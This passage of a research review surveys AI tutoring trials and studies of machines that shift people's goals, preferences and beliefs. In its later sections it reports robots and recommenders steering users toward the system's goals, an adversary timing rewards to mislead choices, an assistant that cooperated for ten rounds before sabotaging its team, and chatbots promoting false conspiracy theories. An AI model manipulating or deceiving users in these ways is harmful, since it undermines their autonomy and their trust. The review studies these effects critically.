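Teachers may be able to get students to use such tools more. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths site that schools in Arizona introduced to 6,000 middle school students. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. The half of students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. The comparison wasn't randomised, and keen students may both practise more and do better. Only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, an amount more commonly recommended for educational software.

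### Do people notice that they learned less?

People are less able to protect themselves from these losses if they don't notice them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that students in Bastani and colleagues' study who had practised with GPT Base did not recognise that their exam performance had suffered.

People also overrate the answers they produce with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems from a law school admissions test. In one, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. However, someone could misjudge their answers without misjudging what they had learned.

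Other trials that asked people directly about their learning suggest the opposite. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who used AI correctly reported learning less than those who coded by hand. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had just used AI scored higher on a test than the others but did not rate their knowledge higher.

Contractor and Reyes also asked students to guess how much AI access had changed their score a week later, or would have changed it. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 percentage points, while those allowed to use it guessed 3.0, close to the measured effect of 3.9. Students may therefore expect too much from AI until they try it on something they will be tested on.

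*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves on simple tasks. Using AI for just two tasks made the error worse and led them to use it more. A student could know that copying an AI's answers teaches them nothing and still do it because they think working alone would take all evening.

### Trials in which AI tutoring worked

Some trials of AI tutors have found large learning gains. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with well-taught physics classes at Harvard in which students worked through problems together. Each of the 194 students had one lesson of each kind. They learned more from the AI tutor in less time, and the earlier preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reports gains more than twice as large as those from the classes.

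The tutor followed the same teaching principles as the classes, so students got a planned lesson rather than an empty chat window. The researchers see the tutor as a way to introduce new material before class, leaving class time for harder problems (Harvard, 2024). The students were unusually able, and two lessons can't show what would happen over a year.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied maths, science and business. Instructors designed their own AI activities, such as coaches that asked leading questions, exam practice, and role-play with simulated clients. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start straight away or a term later, and compared changes in exam scores with earlier years. They counted only exams that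 students took without AI.

Scores rose by 0.32 SD, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. With each class weighted equally, the gain was 0.26 SD. Students' recorded engagement and satisfaction with the course didn't change significantly, so a university that relied on course evaluations would have missed the benefit.

Li and colleagues plausibly attribute their result to the freedom they gave instructors, but instructors who redesign part of a course may also think harder about what their students find difficult. The classes that waited had neither the AI nor the redesign, so the trial can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues also say their result contradicts the other major studies. It does contradict the few they cite, but not the 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled.

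Students can also learn from an ordinary chatbot. In Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to study and write. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.28 SD immediately afterwards and by 0.21 SD a week later (p = 0.068). Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, since it falls to 0.15 SD without the students who admitted breaking the test rules, but nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

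| Trial | What the AI did | What kept students working | Effect on tests without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Gave answers | Little, once they had the answer | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Gave hints | Had to solve the problems | −0.01 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Coached, when students asked | Daily practice sessions | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Contractor and Reyes | Whatever students asked | A fixed study period and a test | +0.21 SD after a week |
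| Li and colleagues | Varied by class | Most instructors required an attempt first | +0.32 SD |

How students used the rest of their time seems to matter at least as much to these results as whether the AI gave them answers. Contractor and Reyes's students spent as long on the task with AI as without it, and shifted some of that time from writing to reading. The Chinese students finished their homework early. The Turkish students also worked in a set session, but they relied on the AI for the skill that the exam tested.

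Contractor and Reyes measured what students learn in a given amount of time, so they say that AI could still reduce learning overall if students use it to study less.

*StudentBench* (2026) also supports this explanation. In its summer 2026 trial, AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate courses, and the AI tutors planned the lessons themselves with little guidance. But the researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort, answered too quickly or kept switching to other browser tabs. The result therefore applies to students who keep working, and the Tennessee trial shows how many might not.

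### Withholding the answer

Tutors that withhold answers usually leave students knowing more than plain chatbots do. In the Turkish trial, the difference was 0.18 SD. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including that one, in which researchers steered people towards learning with the same AI tool. In four of them, this steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The largest gain came from giving engineering students a structured sequence of prompts, in a trial of only 95 people.

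The other two studies show how this can fail. In one, a programming tutor with built-in teaching support produced no more learning than ChatGPT, and neither did better than no AI. In the other, written advice on using ChatGPT to learn led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

That second result gives reason for caution about reminders to think for yourself. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that people handed less work to an AI when they got feedback on how well they were monitoring their own understanding. This is promising, but students can hand over less work without learning more.

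A tutor that withholds answers can also drive students away. In interviews for *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), students short of time resisted sequences of guiding questions they couldn't skip. They were willing to learn the material properly but wanted to decide when it was worth the time. Outside a trial, they can get the answer from another chatbot.

### Requiring an attempt first

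A compromise is to give full help only after the student has tried. Most of Li and colleagues' instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Students in those classes probably did more of their own thinking, but the trial was too small to compare this feature with the others, so the 0.32 SD gain doesn't measure this feature's effect.

In a more direct test of delaying help, described by Contractor and Reyes, Fischer and colleagues had 334 students in Berlin study economics texts with an AI tutor throughout, with the tutor only after ten minutes of reading alone, or with no AI. Having the tutor throughout raised exam scores by 0.34 SD. Scores were 0.13 SD higher when students got the tutor after ten minutes, but that difference was not statistically significant.

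Delay alone therefore doesn't seem to help, and it may waste time that a good explanation would have saved. But attempting a problem is different from reading a text alone, because an attempt can give the student a mistake to learn from and the tutor evidence of what the student misunderstands. No trial described here varied only whether students had to make an attempt.

### Rewarding unassisted performance

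These safeguards are all rules about when to help. A designer could instead reward the tutor for what students can do without it, and let it learn when to give an answer, give a hint or stay silent. Liu, Christian and colleagues argue that AI systems should optimise for people's long-term abilities. No published trial seems to have tested a chatbot tutor trained on such a reward. The linear algebra program described earlier used students' test gains, but it chose activities, not how much help to give.

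An invented example shows why the details would matter. Suppose that giving a student the answer makes their homework right 95% of the time and leaves them with a 40% chance of solving a similar problem alone next week. A hint makes the homework right 70% of the time but raises the later chance to 55%. The designer combines the two:

reward = (1 − *w*) × homework success + *w* × later unassisted success

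Giving the answer scores higher unless *w*, the weight on later performance, is above 0.625. A designer who weighted homework and later performance equally would still get a tutor that always gave answers, because the answer improves homework by 25 points and the hint improves later performance by only 15. If a third of students responded to a hint by getting the answer elsewhere, the hint's later advantage would shrink from 15 points to 10.

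Getting the data is the harder problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether anyone is becoming more capable, while controlled studies can measure that only on a small scale. A company can see that a student has stopped asking about fractions. To find out whether the student has learned fractions or just switched to another chatbot, it would have to test the student without help, and the student would have to agree to it.

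## Can a machine change what people want, and does the change last?

In simulations, a robot using the planning method that exaggerated the robot arm's lag also got people to adopt the robot's goal, although its reward didn't mention their goals. In experiments with real people, machines have changed what people do, sometimes over dozens of meetings. None of the experiments described here shows that what people wanted changed and stayed changed after the machine was gone.

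### A robot that shifts its user's goal

For the arm, the learner model tracked what the person believed about the arm's responsiveness and lag. A person's goal is also just a number in the equations:

person's reward = −Q × (position − goal)² − R × command²

Tian and colleagues instead had the learner model track either the goal or the weights *Q* and *R*, which describe how the person likes to move. The rest of the method stayed the same.

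In the tray simulation described earlier, where the person heads for a full tray, the robot's reward is:

robot's reward = −Q × (position − right tray)² − R × (executed command)² − (executed command − person's command)²

The robot's reward penalises distance from the right tray, effort and intervention. It has no term for what the person wants, whereas the reward used for teaching had a term for the person's error. The robot can still earn more reward by changing the person's goal, because while the two disagree, it must either let the object go to the wrong tray or keep working against the person.

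Suppose the penalty for overriding the person is 1 point on every delivery, while the penalty for pushing hard enough to change their mind is 3 points on each of the first two deliveries and nothing afterwards. Overriding has the lower total penalty over five deliveries (5 points against 6), but changing the person's mind has the lower total over ten (6 against 10).

The robot in the simulation did much the same. It pushed hard early on, then helped less as the person adopted its goal, and the task cost fell. Tian and colleagues also simulated a robot whose model treated the person's goal as fixed. It pushed too weakly to change the goal, so the disagreement kept adding to the task cost, and the robot ended up carrying out the person's commands unchanged. The person kept their original goal only because that robot did not model how the goal might change.

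The other simulation was about how to reach for a cup. The person preferred a straight line, but the robot had information that grasps fail less often when the arm moves above the cup and then straight down. Again, the robot's early effort shifted the person's preference.

These simulated people were easy to persuade. In the tray task, the person had a probability for each tray and updated it by Bayes' rule, treating the arm's movement as evidence of which tray they wanted, even though the robot had produced half of that movement. Suppose someone starts out 8 to 1 in favour of the left tray, and each movement is twice as likely if they want the right one. After three movements the odds are even, and after six they are 8 to 1 in favour of the right tray.

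The simulations show what a planner will do if people change their goals in this way, but not whether people do. A real person who points left and sees the robot arm go right might just point left more firmly.

Tian and colleagues also note that the person could be described as keeping the same goal, such as putting the object away, and changing only the subgoal. On that description, the robot corrected the person's mistaken belief about which tray had room. They expect that robots will often fail to represent the difference between a mistaken belief and a preference, and a robot that can't distinguish them will try to change both in the same way.

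### Influence learned from recorded games

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied real people using a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a small kitchen and score points by cooking and delivering soups. They trained software agents only on recordings of people playing together, without a simulator or any practice with people.

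For one pair of kitchens, the researchers had 20 recordings of ordinary play and five in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without their partner knowing. They then changed the scoring so that a soup counted double if the human delivered it in one kitchen, or if it contained only tomatoes in the other.

In the kitchen where human deliveries were rewarded, the agent learned to leave a plate near its partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this on purpose, but some players had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. The learning algorithm assigns each situation a value based on what can follow from it. A plate within the partner's reach often led to a delivered soup, so putting one there became valuable too.

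This agent scored higher on average than agents that copied the recorded players, copied only the best games, or trained against other software players. Ten people played with each agent, for 30 games per kitchen.

In two other kitchens, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from the partner's recent moves. Tomato soup again counted double, and the agent learned to stand in front of the onions only while its partner seemed to be heading for them, then go back to its own work. It scored better than agents that didn't estimate the partner's strategy separately.

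To check that the agents weren't just better at cooking, Hong and colleagues paired them with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the agents then scored about the same, so the advantage with people probably came from changing what the people did. The researchers also point out that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because no soup is ready at the start and players improve with practice.

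The players' preferences probably didn't change. A player who fetches tomatoes because someone is blocking the onions may go back to onions in the next game, and the researchers don't report whether players did. Telling players that tomatoes counted double would probably have worked faster, and would have let them judge the advice. Hong and colleagues warn that the same methods can do harm when the agent has the wrong objective.

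### Why people stop responding

A machine's influence over people's behaviour often fades. For example, drivers learned to ignore or avoid a robot car. Sagheb and colleagues blame the car's fixed model of human drivers, which predicted that anyone who yielded the first time would yield every time.

Their alternative represents the person at two levels, with a strategy, such as driving defensively, and a rule for changing it. The rule might be "slow down if the robot cuts in". After the robot has cut in several times, it might become "speed up before the robot can cut in":

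person's action = policy(situation, strategy)

next strategy = f(situation, actions, strategy, rule)

next rule = g(situation, actions, rule)

The robot observes the positions of the cars but has to infer the strategy and the rule. This makes the planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). To plan, the robot has to consider how cutting in now will affect the driver's response at later meetings. Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods are special cases in which the rule never changes.

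Under one definition, a robot's behaviour is influential if it earns the robot more reward than its original behaviour and makes the person act differently. The definition doesn't require the person to benefit. In the accompanying experiments, the robots' gains often came at people's expense.

In one experiment, 11 people walked back and forth across a room, carrying blocks to build a tower, while a drone flew across their path. Each person made 25 crossings with a standard drone and 25 with a drone that used a simplified version of the new method. The new drone's planner maximised:

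reward = forward progress − penalty for collisions + λ × person's uncertainty about the drone's aims

The uncertainty term rewarded the drone for being hard to predict, so it switched at random between a cautious style, in which it gave way while the person was still some distance off, and a bolder one, in which it gave way only when the person was close.

The new drone spent less time backing away from people (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). But this measures the drone's behaviour, and a drone that sometimes waits longer before giving way may back away less even if people behave the same. The analysis also seems to treat repeated crossings by the same 11 people as independent, and its 327 degrees of freedom are hard to reconcile with 275 pairs of crossings. The standard drone backed away for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but that difference could be chance (p =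 0.09), so its influence did not clearly fade.

The driving experiment is better evidence because it measured what people did and included a more demanding comparison. Twenty people drove a simulated car alongside three robot cars, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One robot car used the standard method, another used the standard method with random noise added to its actions, and the third used the full two-level model.

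People made less progress along the road with the two-level car than with either of the others (p < 0.001 for both). The effect of the method was larger on the highway (F = 97.7) than at the intersection (F = 25.9). The two-level car also had fewer collisions than either of the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway. In the researchers' sample drives, the two-level car still crossed the intersection before the person at the end, but people had found ways around the other two.

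The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the analysis seems to treat the 600 drives per road type as independent when they came from 20 people. Still, the result suggests that a planner can keep its influence longer if it models how people adapt, and that erratic behavior alone is not enough.

People said they changed their own driving more with the two-level car, and they rated it the least predictable, which is the opposite of what a teacher would want. The robot arm's reward increased as the person understood the arm better, while the drone's increased as people became less sure of its goal.

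The drivers' goals probably stayed the same, because they still earned points for making progress, though the car kept them from earning as many. Sagheb and colleagues call this long-term influence, but it lasted only as long as the car kept adjusting to the drivers. The researchers didn't test whether people drove more defensively the next day or around other cars.

### Whose preferences count?

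If a machine changed what someone wanted, that person might later be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order her a burger. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier request and her new one.

An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so it can't describe this conflict. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic-reward MDP* has a reward function for each state of mind the person might be in. A state of mind here can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The machine's actions can change the person's state of mind, and each reward function scores every action, including those taken while the person was in a different state of mind.

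In the main example, a recommender system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his usual self.

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob's rating | +10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob's rating | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system makes five choices, starting with the usual Bob. The totals depend on whose ratings count:

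| Whose ratings count | Always leave him alone | Always show theories | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 50 | −500 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at each moment | 50 | 300 | Show theories |
| Bob's at the end | 50 | 500 | Show theories |

If the system shows Bob theories, the ratings he gives at each moment cost it 100 points on the first choice and earn it 100 on each of the other four. Leaving him alone scores higher over two choices (20 points against 0), but showing theories scores higher over three (100 against 30). Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. A system that plans far enough ahead will change the person if it can then earn a higher average rating than it ever could before.

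Judging by Bob's final ratings is worse still. By that standard, the system should make him a believer even when there is only a single choice, because he will then give that choice 100 points. His earlier objections don't count at all.

Using the ratings taken at each moment also assumes, questionably, that a point means the same to both Bobs. If all the believer's ratings were divided by ten, he would give +10 for theories and −10 for being left alone. He would still prefer theories, but turning Bob into the believer would no longer raise the system's total, however long the plan. The system would lose 100 points at the start and then gain 10 a turn, the same as it would have gained each turn by leaving Bob alone. Measuring either Bob's choices would not show which scale is right.

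### When the first preferences count

Judging by Bob's initial preferences protects him here only because he started as his usual self. If he was already a believer when the system learned his ratings, its best plan would be to keep him one, and to change him back if he stopped believing by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

Lock-in can also block harmless learning, as they show with a variation on *Overcooked* in which people come to enjoy whatever they do. Enjoyment of carrying onions runs from 0 to 1, and after each onion:

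new enjoyment = (1 + old enjoyment) / 2

This is the learning rule from the robot arm with a rate of 0.5 and a target of 1. Someone whose enjoyment of onions starts at 0 reaches 0.5 after one onion and 0.875 after three. Carrying a plate instead halves that enjoyment.

Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so an onion lover can get two more points of enjoyment from it than a plate lover. A robot that maximises enjoyment at each moment may therefore block the plates until the person learns to like onions. A robot that optimises for the person's initial preferences may stop someone who starts out liking only plates from ever picking up an onion, even when carrying one would raise the team's score.

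An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can even end up trying to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet even though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet, and will keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

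### Rules that allow only some changes

Several other rules are meant to limit a system's influence while still letting the person's preferences change. One evaluates each choice by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. A stricter rule forbids any plan that alters how the person's preferences would have developed on their own. Another limits the system to planning one step ahead, so that it can't plan for the later benefits of changing someone's preferences.

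Carroll and colleagues also propose a unanimity rule, which allows a plan only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The table shows the results of applying these rules to Bob, Derek and Diana. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but after exercising she favours nudges.

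| Rule | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Don't nudge |
| Preferences at each moment | Show theories | Leave him alone | Nudge |
| Final preferences | Show theories | Encourage poetry until the last step | Nudge |
| Preferences without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Don't nudge |
| No change from natural development | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Don't nudge |
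| One step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Don't nudge |
| Unanimity | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Don't nudge |

For Derek, the rule based on final preferences has an odd result. The system encourages poetry until the end and then stops, apparently so that Derek becomes ambitious again in time to approve of it all.

Bob and Diana get matching answers in every row because Carroll and colleagues gave them the same numbers. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might be glad if it nudged Diana. No rule that uses only these numbers can treat the two cases differently, so a designer needs some other reason to do so, such as evidence that exercise is good for people.

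Planning only one step ahead rules out forms of influence that take a long time to work, but it also ignores long-term harms. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, even if the user then loses trust in everything it recommends, whereas one that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

The unanimity rule is the safest for all three people, and unlike a sum over moments, it doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's. But it often permits nothing, and it might even stop the tray robot from helping. If the robot has recorded only that the person wants the left tray, the original version of the person would object to the right one, and the robot would have to let them use the left tray even though it has no room. The robot can help if it has instead recorded that the person wants the object put away safely, because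 both versions of the person agree on that.

### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

A less rigid remedy allows some influence but makes it costly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating how a new recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it. They trained a neural network on simulated users' past choices to predict how those users' preferences would develop under a different recommender. They then compared the predictions with "safe" shifts, which are changes that the designers already trust:

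size of shift = value of the chosen items by the person's actual preferences − value of the same items by the safe preferences

Suppose that after a year with the system, someone values a crime series at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.4 under their safe preferences. The shift for that item is 0.5. If a nature film's value is 0.8 under both sets of preferences, the shift is 0, so the recommender can still suggest it without penalty.

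In the simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender was expected to do well, since its training and its evaluation both favoured small shifts. The simulation shows that a system can reduce preference shifts and still keep users engaged, if users behave as the simulation assumes.

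The hard part is choosing the baseline. The simplest baseline is the person's initial preferences, but preferences also change on their own, and this baseline treats all such change as suspect. The researchers' other baseline is how preferences would have shifted naturally, which they approximate with a recommender that picks items at random.

Whether a system has influenced someone can depend on which of these baselines we use. Suppose someone's interest in politics is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a random feed it would fall to 0.3 over a year, but with the new recommender it stays at 0.5. The recommender has caused no shift relative to their initial preferences, but a shift of 0.2 relative to natural development.

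A random feed also differs from no feed. Someone who watches random videos for a year will see many things they would never have looked for, and without the app they might have spent the time with friends or on a different app. In their later work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues concede that it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" means for a real system. For their clickbait example, they had to pick ordinary news as the default, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

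Even a perfect estimate of how someone's preferences would develop without the system wouldn't show that this development was good. The person might have drifted into gambling, and a penalty for changing their natural course would discourage the recommender from steering them away. A tutor would face the same penalty for teaching, since the student would have learned less without the tutor. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe preference shifts can be complete.

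### Telling a change of mind from noise

A penalty also requires the system to detect that a preference has changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people's moral preferences over time and argues that methods that learn from people's choices are poor at working out how and why those preferences change.

Noise in people's answers can look like a change in what they want. Suppose someone deciding which of two patients should get a kidney picks the younger one 70% of the time whenever the case comes up. If they judge the same case twice, a month apart, their answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though their preferences haven't changed. A system that treated every switch as a change of mind would keep adjusting to noise, while one that treated every switch as noise would miss real changes, including any it had caused.

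*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that has shaped people's choices to suit its own objective can look as successful as one that respects them. The paper recommends borrowing models of changing, layered preferences from economics and political science.

Alice's first request shows why layers could help. When she asked the assistant to refuse her later orders, she expressed a preference about which of her future preferences should count. The 2024 model can't represent such a preference directly, because its reward functions rate actions and not changes from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a way to do so. Bob could then say that he doesn't want to become a believer, and Diana could say that she would like to become someone who enjoys exercise.

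This would separate the two cases that look the same in the numbers, but a system could influence these preferences too. If it asked Bob for his views only after he had become a believer, he might well approve of how he became one. Asking beforehand avoids that problem but limits what people can learn, because someone who has never heard jazz can't say whether they would want to become a jazz lover.

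## How far can an AI teacher mislead the person it teaches?

Choices in a game and beliefs about facts, unlike preferences, often have a correct answer, so researchers can measure how far a machine misleads people. In experiments, software has got people to choose one of two equally rewarded options 70% of the time, and chatbots have moved political opinions by around 10 points out of 100. Much of this influence came from real rewards and accurate claims, which the software selected or timed to favor a particular choice or opinion. Few researchers checked how long the effects lasted, and none showed that an AI had permanently changed how someone learns.

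### Steering choices with real rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, ran the closest test of a teacher that works against its student. As with the robot arm, they fitted a model of the learner to records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. This model was a neural network that predicted each choice. They then trained a second program, the *adversary*, against the model and tested it on new people.

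In the main task, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay, to make people favour one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, and people always received what it had assigned to the square they chose.

The learner model was built from data from 484 people, and another 157 people faced the adversary. Those 157 chose the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for an even split. Simulated people chose it 76% of the time.

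An invented example shows how the timing of rewards can mislead a person. Suppose an adversary assigns 25 rewards to each of two squares over 100 trials. On 50 of the trials, it can tell that the person has a 90% chance of choosing the left square, and on the other 50 the person is equally likely to choose either. The person will choose left about 70 times. If the adversary puts all the rewards on the 50 predictable trials, the person will collect about 22.5 of the left square's rewards and only 2.5 of the right's. The left square will seem to give a reward 32% of the time and the right 8%, so the person's preference for the left is reasonable given what they saw, even though both squares had the same number of rewards.

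In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target square until the learner settled on it, then used up the other square's rewards while the learner wasn't choosing it. Some learners tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back, and the adversary placed a reward there just after they left.

These tactics depended on an accurate model of the learner. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the human-based learner model to choose the target only 58% of the time. An inaccurate model of the learner therefore makes harmful teachers less effective, as it does helpful ones.

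In the second task, the adversary needed less information about the person. People pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on 35 of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about how each person was responding. It put more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

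The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to return. An adversary that played the partner and maximised its own earnings repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. When the software used the same learner model but was rewarded for equal earnings, it narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

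People learned in the tasks with feedback, in that earlier results changed their later choices. But Dezfouli and colleagues didn't measure anything after the tasks ended or test any defences.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) extends this kind of attack to teams of people with an AI assistant. The assistant behaved normally for ten rounds and then worked against the team for 15. For 12 teams, it planned with a cognitive model of the learners adapted from earlier research, and for the other 13, with a model learned from data. Both groups scored below the level projected from their first ten rounds, but the shortfall was significant only with the learned model (p < 0.01, against p = 0.12 with the cognitive model). The assistant also did significantly more damage with the learned model than with the cognitive one (p < 0.05).

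### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can choose which claims to make, though it can't hand out rewards. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

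Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's opinions would change. The program was, in effect, a learner model for opinions. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the program predicted would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model.

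The table shows how the main changes affected persuasion and accuracy. A claim counts as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100 in an automated fact-check, whose scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | From 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
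| Choosing replies by predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 points | Down 2 percentage points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older version | +3.5 points | Down 13 percentage points |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 points | Up, among models with the same later training |

The most persuasive settings also produced the most checkable claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that differences in the number of claims explain 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions.

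False claims don't seem to have been persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. These claims seem more like a by-product of pushing a model to supply as many claims as it can, so a designer who rewarded only persuasion would probably get more false claims even without asking for them.

With the most persuasive combination of settings, the estimated effect was 16 points, and 27 points among people who disagreed at the start. With these settings, the chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

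A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions, or roughly 4 points. The researchers measured this one-off persuasion but didn't test whether the conversations changed how people judged later arguments, and they tested no defences. They also doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with a chatbot outside a paid study.

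### Does the chatbot need to know the person?

In these experiments, personal data added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons, and in some versions also trained them on nine further details, such as age, gender and party. These results give little support to the assumption behind many fears about learner models, that an AI could use personal data to find each person's weak spots.

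Telling the model to use facts increased persuasion five times as much as personal data did. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so personal data added about as much as one and a half extra claims. This comparison is rough because the figure for claims comes from comparing prompts that may also have differed in other ways.

This is good evidence that a profile of someone's background gives a chatbot little extra power in a single conversation. It is weaker evidence about learner models that track what a person has just done, because a chatbot already gets some of that information from the person's replies, with or without a profile. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had no profiles, but it relied heavily on each person's recent choices to hide rewards from them.

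### Correcting beliefs and corrupting them

Facts can also help people who hold false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied with evidence against their particular reasons, while a control group talked with it about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%. The effect lasted at least two months, and belief in other conspiracy theories also fell.

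According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false. A later report by the ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, attributes the effect mainly to the facts in the chatbot's replies.

*Science* issued a warning about the paper in 2026. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses and the same reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy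 theories*. The main finding therefore looks sound, but the evidence that it lasts is weaker because only the first of the two original experiments included follow-ups.

Chatbots can also raise people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they can lower it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure of with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

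The truth had some advantages. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. The share of people who said they would post online in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it. With the three models that mostly followed instructions to promote the theory, the share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these rises was significant.

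A misleading conversation with an AI might leave someone more open to the next one. In the experiment without safeguards, trust in AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale after the chatbot promoted a theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against one. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. The researchers didn't test whether people became easier to mislead a second time. They also had to correct the false claims at the end of each session, so it is unclear how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

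### Biases that nobody intended

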